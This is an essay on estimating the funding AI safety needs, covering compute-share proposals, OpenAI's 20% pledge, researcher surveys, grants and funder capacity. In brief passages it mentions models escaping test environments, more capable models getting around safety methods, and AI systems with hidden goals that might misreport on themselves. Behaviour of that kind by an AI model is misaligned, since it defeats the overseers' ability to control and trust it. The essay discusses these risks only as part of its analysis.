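- **Capability research pays.** Safety rises to 18% of all computing power and capability research falls to 37%. In Gan's model, research speed varies with the square root of the computing power behind it, so models would improve about 14% more slowly.
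- **Customers pay.** Safety has to rise to 25%, because the research total grows as well. Customers' share falls from 45% to 25%.

One AI company's 2026 accounts, cited by Gan, show that at least 73% of its computing spending was for purposes other than serving paying customers. With those figures, Gan's model implies that it is cheaper to take the extra computing power for safety from capability research, even if customers could have used all the computing power freed when that research finished.

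### Why safety should cost a share of anything

There are good reasons to tie safety spending to AI spending. More capable systems are probably more dangerous and usually cost more to build. Researchers who want to test the largest models need a lot of computing power, and safety teams have to compete for staff with teams that can pay market salaries. A safety budget set as a share of AI spending also grows with that spending, without having to be renegotiated each year.

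None of this shows that the right share is a third. Suppose two companies train identical models, but one pays twice as much for its chips. A fixed share would make that company spend twice as much on safety, though its model is no more dangerous. If a better training method then halved both companies' costs, their safety budgets would also halve, though the models would be as dangerous as before.

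A company told to spend a third of its budget on safety would also have an obvious incentive to define safety generously. Outsiders can count computing power fairly easily, and Gan cites research suggesting that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, because legitimate safety research can also make models more capable.

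Gan's results give some support to a fixed share. Across the possibilities the paper tests, a regulator who commits to a constant share before knowing how safety research works loses little, except when safety work also speeds up capability. Capability work is then easy to relabel as safety work. The model also assumes that safety knowledge grows with safety's share of computing power rather than the amount it uses. If progress depended on the amount, a constant share of a fast-growing total would produce faster and faster progress, and a smaller share might be enough.

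The proposal to spend a third of the budget on safety is best understood as a judgement about priorities. It is reasonable for people who think companies badly neglect safety, and it gives a regulator a specific figure to put in a rule. But a third of the budget could be ten times what safety requires or a tenth of it, and we can't tell which from the size of the budget.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

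In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured, over the following four years, to research on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

The words "secured by then" exclude any computing power the company acquires later. Suppose a company has secured enough for 100 units of work and pledges 20 of them over four years, or five a year. If it keeps buying chips and uses 400 units in the fourth year, the pledge will cover just over 1% of that year's work. A company could therefore keep such a promise while safety's share of its computing power fell every year.

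OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the research in May 2024, less than a year after the pledge. *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received the computing power OpenAI had promised.

Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, it would have been weak evidence of how much was needed. The company planned to solve the problem within four years and said it would put 20% towards the attempt, but a funder can set such a figure without knowing whether it is enough.

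### What researchers say when asked

Surveys have put the question of priority to AI researchers since 2016. The results look remarkably consistent in recent years.

| Survey | Researchers who want safety prioritised more |
|---|---|
| 2016 survey by AI Impacts and others | 47% |
| *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) | 68% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 70% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 72% |

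In the 2023 survey, 1,329 people answered a question about how much society should prioritize AI safety research, "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". Of these, 36% chose "more", 34% "much more" and 22% "about the same", while 8% wanted less.

AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the organisation sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10% responded, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

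Low response rates are common in surveys like this, but worried researchers may have been more likely to respond than others. AI Impacts checked for one kind of bias in 2023 and found that authors with more than 1,000 citations were less likely to take part, but that seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was. Researchers at the leading AI companies, who know most about what safety teams lack, are probably underrepresented in the 2024 sample because those companies now publish less in the venues that AI Impacts drew on.

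The answers "more" and "much more" don't specify an amount, which is a bigger difficulty for anyone who wants a budget. "More" could mean that safety research needs only 10% more effort, and "much more" is the strongest answer available even to someone who thinks it needs a thousand times as much.

"Currently" also refers to December 2024, when respondents judged the effort they saw. Coefficient Giving's yearly commitments have since grown about sixfold. Some of the 72% might now be satisfied, while others may have become more worried because AI has advanced, but we can't tell from the survey how many are in each group.

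The question is also broad. The examples AI Impacts gave respondents include both research on existential risks and methods for reducing bias in AI models. In the 2024 survey, 83% of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would help spread false information, compared with 46% who were that concerned about a powerful AI system with badly set goals. Some support for "more safety research" must therefore come from respondents who are thinking mainly of deepfakes.

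In 2023, AI Impacts also asked a narrower question. It showed respondents the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a very capable system might pursue goals that don't match human values, then asked how valuable it was to work on that problem compared with other problems in AI. Of those who answered, 31% said it was more valuable, 30% said less and 39% said about the same. But 57% thought the problem was harder than others in AI, and 13% thought it was easier.

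Those answers are consistent if some researchers think the problem is important but doubt that today's work will solve it. They are evidence about solvability, which a question about priority doesn't measure. They don't show how much solving the problem would cost, because nobody asked the researchers how many years of work "harder" means.

### Grants with a price on them

Funders put prices on AI safety work through individual grants. Grants from grantmaking.ai, a new fund housed at Manifund, offer a small example of what a bottom-up estimate might look like. In 2026, the fund gave $1 million to 33 projects, an average of about $30,000 each. Reviewers had endorsed 91 of the 581 applications. Supporting all 91 at the same average would have cost about $2.8 million, so by that measure the round met 36% of the need.

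A gap of $1.8 million is tiny compared with the hundreds of billions in Jones's recommended budgets, but it measures only the cost of the good proposals that happened to reach one small fund. A fund with $100 million would have attracted other applicants with bigger plans, as a larger loss and damage fund might have done for climate.

Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for technical research was similar. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, the foundation expected to spend roughly $40 million across 21 research areas, an average of about $1.9 million each, and substantially more if the applications were good enough. The budget depended on the applications and was not an estimate of what it would cost to answer the questions in those areas.

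By 2026 the foundation was willing to spend four times that sum on one organisation, approving $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research group led by Geoffrey Irving. It also launched Project Tailwind, which looks for people to start AI safety organisations and offers them from $200,000 at the earliest stage to $200 million or more for expansion.

Public programmes are costed too, though generally at smaller sums. AI Forge, run jointly by the American defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers universities about $1.5 million for a year's work on topics such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The Alignment Project at Britain's AI Security Institute is worth over £27 million, with contributions from companies and philanthropies.

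Adding up all these grants would give current spending again. To estimate the funding needed, someone would have to list the remaining work and cost it.

### What the field can use this year

Funders can say more about how much money the field could use well in the near future. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argued that many organisations could spend more money effectively. A year later, the foundation said that a lack of staff time was the main thing keeping it from doing more good, and that there were more promising projects than people to work on them. It expects to keep rejecting some good proposals so that its staff can focus on the most important ones.

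*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by the foundation's AI staff, extended a hiring deadline because too few people had applied. It calls the supply of founders another bottleneck, but argues that grantmakers can find more founders if they have time to look. Manifund estimates that the thirteen funders together have only about 140 full-time staff for AI safety, or $13 million per staff member for 2026. At the OpenAI Foundation, three publicly named staff would be responsible for $250 million.

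These limits can change quickly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend $14 million to $28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million. Lightcone Commons, a new fund, originally expected its first round to be $15 million to $25 million and now expects about $45 million. The evaluators evidently found more projects they liked or had more money to offer, but nobody knows yet whether the additional projects were as good as the first ones.

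Funders who can find good projects could soon no longer be short of money. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient Giving's chief executive says new philanthropy could reach about $40 billion a year across all causes if OpenAI and Anthropic go public. A tenth of that would be more than twice what the thirteen funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

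How much the field can use this year is weak evidence of how much it will eventually need. Suppose AI safety could make good use of $2 billion this year, that this capacity grew by 50% a year, and that solving the problem would take $50 billion in total. Even with unlimited money, the field could use only $9.5 billion in the first three years and wouldn't reach $50 billion until the seventh.

At $2 billion, AI safety would be fully funded for this year, but 96% of the total work would remain. A donor could still help by paying for training or new organisations, which would let the field use more money later. Coefficient Giving argues for acting early for this reason, because organisations need time to hire and plan before they can spend more.

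### Why the total is so hard to estimate

Climate modellers can get from a temperature goal to a sum of money because there is something physical to count at each step.

AI safety has no unit for measuring progress comparable to a tonne of carbon dioxide. Researchers can count papers, or measure how often a model breaks its instructions in a test, but nobody knows how much a better test result lowers the chance of catastrophe. The chance itself is a matter of judgement. The median respondent to AI Impacts put the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment at 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. A planner who used those answers to track progress would conclude that the risk had doubled despite a year of safety research.

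AI safety also has no priced list of solutions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) comes closest to a shared agenda. Dozens of researchers from universities and AI developers contributed to it, along with people from governments and civil society, and its steering committee includes Yoshua Bengio and at least five of his co-authors on the proposal for a third of research budgets. Funders can use the list to decide what to study. Project Drawdown could price its 80 climate measures because people already knew how to build what each required, whereas the cost of answering a research question depends on how many attempts fail before one works.

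In 2023, the AI company Anthropic set out three scenarios for how hard AI safety might turn out to be, and they imply very different budgets.

| Scenario | What it assumes | What it implies for spending |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Methods that already exist, with modest improvements, are largely enough | A small research budget, plus the cost of applying those methods to each new system |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is a real possibility, but a major scientific and engineering effort can prevent it | A large budget that nobody can yet specify |
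| Pessimistic | People cannot reliably control systems much more capable than themselves | No research budget is enough, and the only safe course is not to build such systems |

If the optimistic scenario needs $5 billion a year and the intermediate one $500 billion, the philanthropic money expected in 2026 would meet 37% of the need in the first case and 0.4% in the second. In the pessimistic scenario the funded share is undefined, because there is no required sum to divide by. Averaging the three would hide these differences, which matter most to a planner.

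A low funded share wouldn't reliably show where money is most useful, either. In the pessimistic scenario, research might still be extremely valuable if it gave governments convincing evidence that they should stop AI development. Anthropic said it would try to provide such evidence in that scenario.

A method that makes this year's AI models safe may also fail on next year's, because a more capable model may find ways around it. In Gan's model, danger rises with capability, so a lab that keeps improving its models has to keep learning more about safety to stop the danger from rising. Delay has made climate targets harder to meet too, but coal plants do not become better able to get around the measures used to control them.

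### The parts that can be priced now

Some specialists would reasonably object that this applies only to one part of AI safety, giving very capable systems the right goals. Testing models and protecting them from theft are more familiar jobs, and a planner can price the people, equipment and contracts they require.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) draws on expert judgement. Its organisers asked more than 20 specialists in AI, cybersecurity, national security and policy to name the ten most important and the ten most cost-effective priorities for AI security. Fourteen people scored the priorities at a workshop, and expert authors then proposed concrete projects for each one and described what success would look like.

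It is sensible to ask about importance and cost-effectiveness separately. A priority can be important because a lot of work remains, which is close to what a funding gap measures, and still be a poor use of the next dollar. The scores are averages of expert opinion, so they don't prove that any project would be worthwhile, but an engineer could work out a project's cost from its description.

Funders have also started to put prices on parts of AI oversight. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million to whoever gets leading AI companies to inspect one another for risks such as a model escaping from a test environment. The prize is an incentive and doesn't represent the full cost of an inspection, but it gives a rough sense of the sums involved.

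The cost of evaluation could be simple to calculate. If companies released 20 powerful models a year and three outside teams tested each one, at $2 million per team for each model, testing would cost $120 million a year. These numbers are invented, but a government could replace them with real figures and correct those the following year.

Adding up the parts of AI safety that have cost estimates would give a minimum for the need, because the other parts would count as zero, as uncosted projects do in developing countries' climate plans. If testing and security came to $1 billion a year, dividing the $1.85 billion that philanthropies expect to give by that figure would make AI safety look 185% funded, even though the total left out the uncosted work. Comparing spending on testing with the cost of testing would give a meaningful funded share.

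### Research that AI makes cheaper

Any estimate of research costs may also become outdated quickly, because AI systems now do some of the research. In one small example, Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the paper's algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, then checked the output and took responsibility for it. Gan is the paper's only human author and wrote it as one of a group of four papers in 2026. A few years ago, a project like that would probably have needed research assistants.

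If it becomes normal for AI to do safety research, a budget based on researchers' salaries will overstate the cost of work that AI can do and a person can quickly check. Work that is slow to check will get cheaper much more gradually. Automation is well suited to proofs, which a person or another program can check line by line, but poorly suited to establishing that a model has no hidden goals, particularly if the system making that claim might have hidden goals too.

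Some of the saving would be spent on computing power. Coefficient Giving already encourages its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets. The need for researchers' time could therefore fall while the need for money rose, and counting full-time staff would then give a very different impression from counting dollars.

Automation also helps researchers make AI more capable. In Gan's scenario, the strongest models do capability research ten times as fast as the initial models do with the same computing power. Even if automation makes safety research cheaper, it might therefore leave less time to do it.

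### Time instead of money

Some of the people most worried about AI are asking for more time. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called on AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in a September 2026 essay for slowing development and, as Gan describes it, using the time gained for safety research. The AI Futures Project wants a monthly limit on risk, along with minimum shares of computing power for safety research and for customers.

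More money can't always replace time. A lab with twice the budget can run twice as many experiments at once, but if each experiment depends on the result of the last, it may not finish any sooner. Money also can't shorten a six-month study of how a model behaves in real use.

No total of AI safety spending includes the revenue companies give up when they delay a model for safety reasons. Suppose a company expects a new model to bring in $10 billion a year and holds it back for three months to study it. The company gives up as much as $2.5 billion in sales, but its safety budget may not change. If every company did this, the world could be making an enormous effort on safety while recorded spending stayed close to zero.

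In principle, an economist can put a monetary value on delay. Gan measures every policy by the services customers lose, either because computing power goes to safety or because better models arrive late. The main calculations allow customers to lose about two months' worth of services. This measure captures more of the cost of safety than a list of grants does, although the size of the estimate depends on the assumptions in Gan's model.

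Slowing AI development has risks too. Gan separates the risk from training a stronger model, which doesn't depend on the speed of training, from the risk of having a model in use, which builds up every month. Slower development therefore prolongs the world's exposure to existing models. Gan also caps any modelled delay at 12 months, because a rival might overtake a company that waits.

Researchers agree much less about how fast AI should progress than about safety research. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts asked in 2024 what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose slower, 34% faster and 29% the current speed. The share who wanted much slower progress had risen from 5% to 9% in a year. More safety research had about twice as much support as slower progress. In October 2026, nearly 40% of 103 researchers polled by the news site Cybernews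 wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, but that poll is too small to show a trend.
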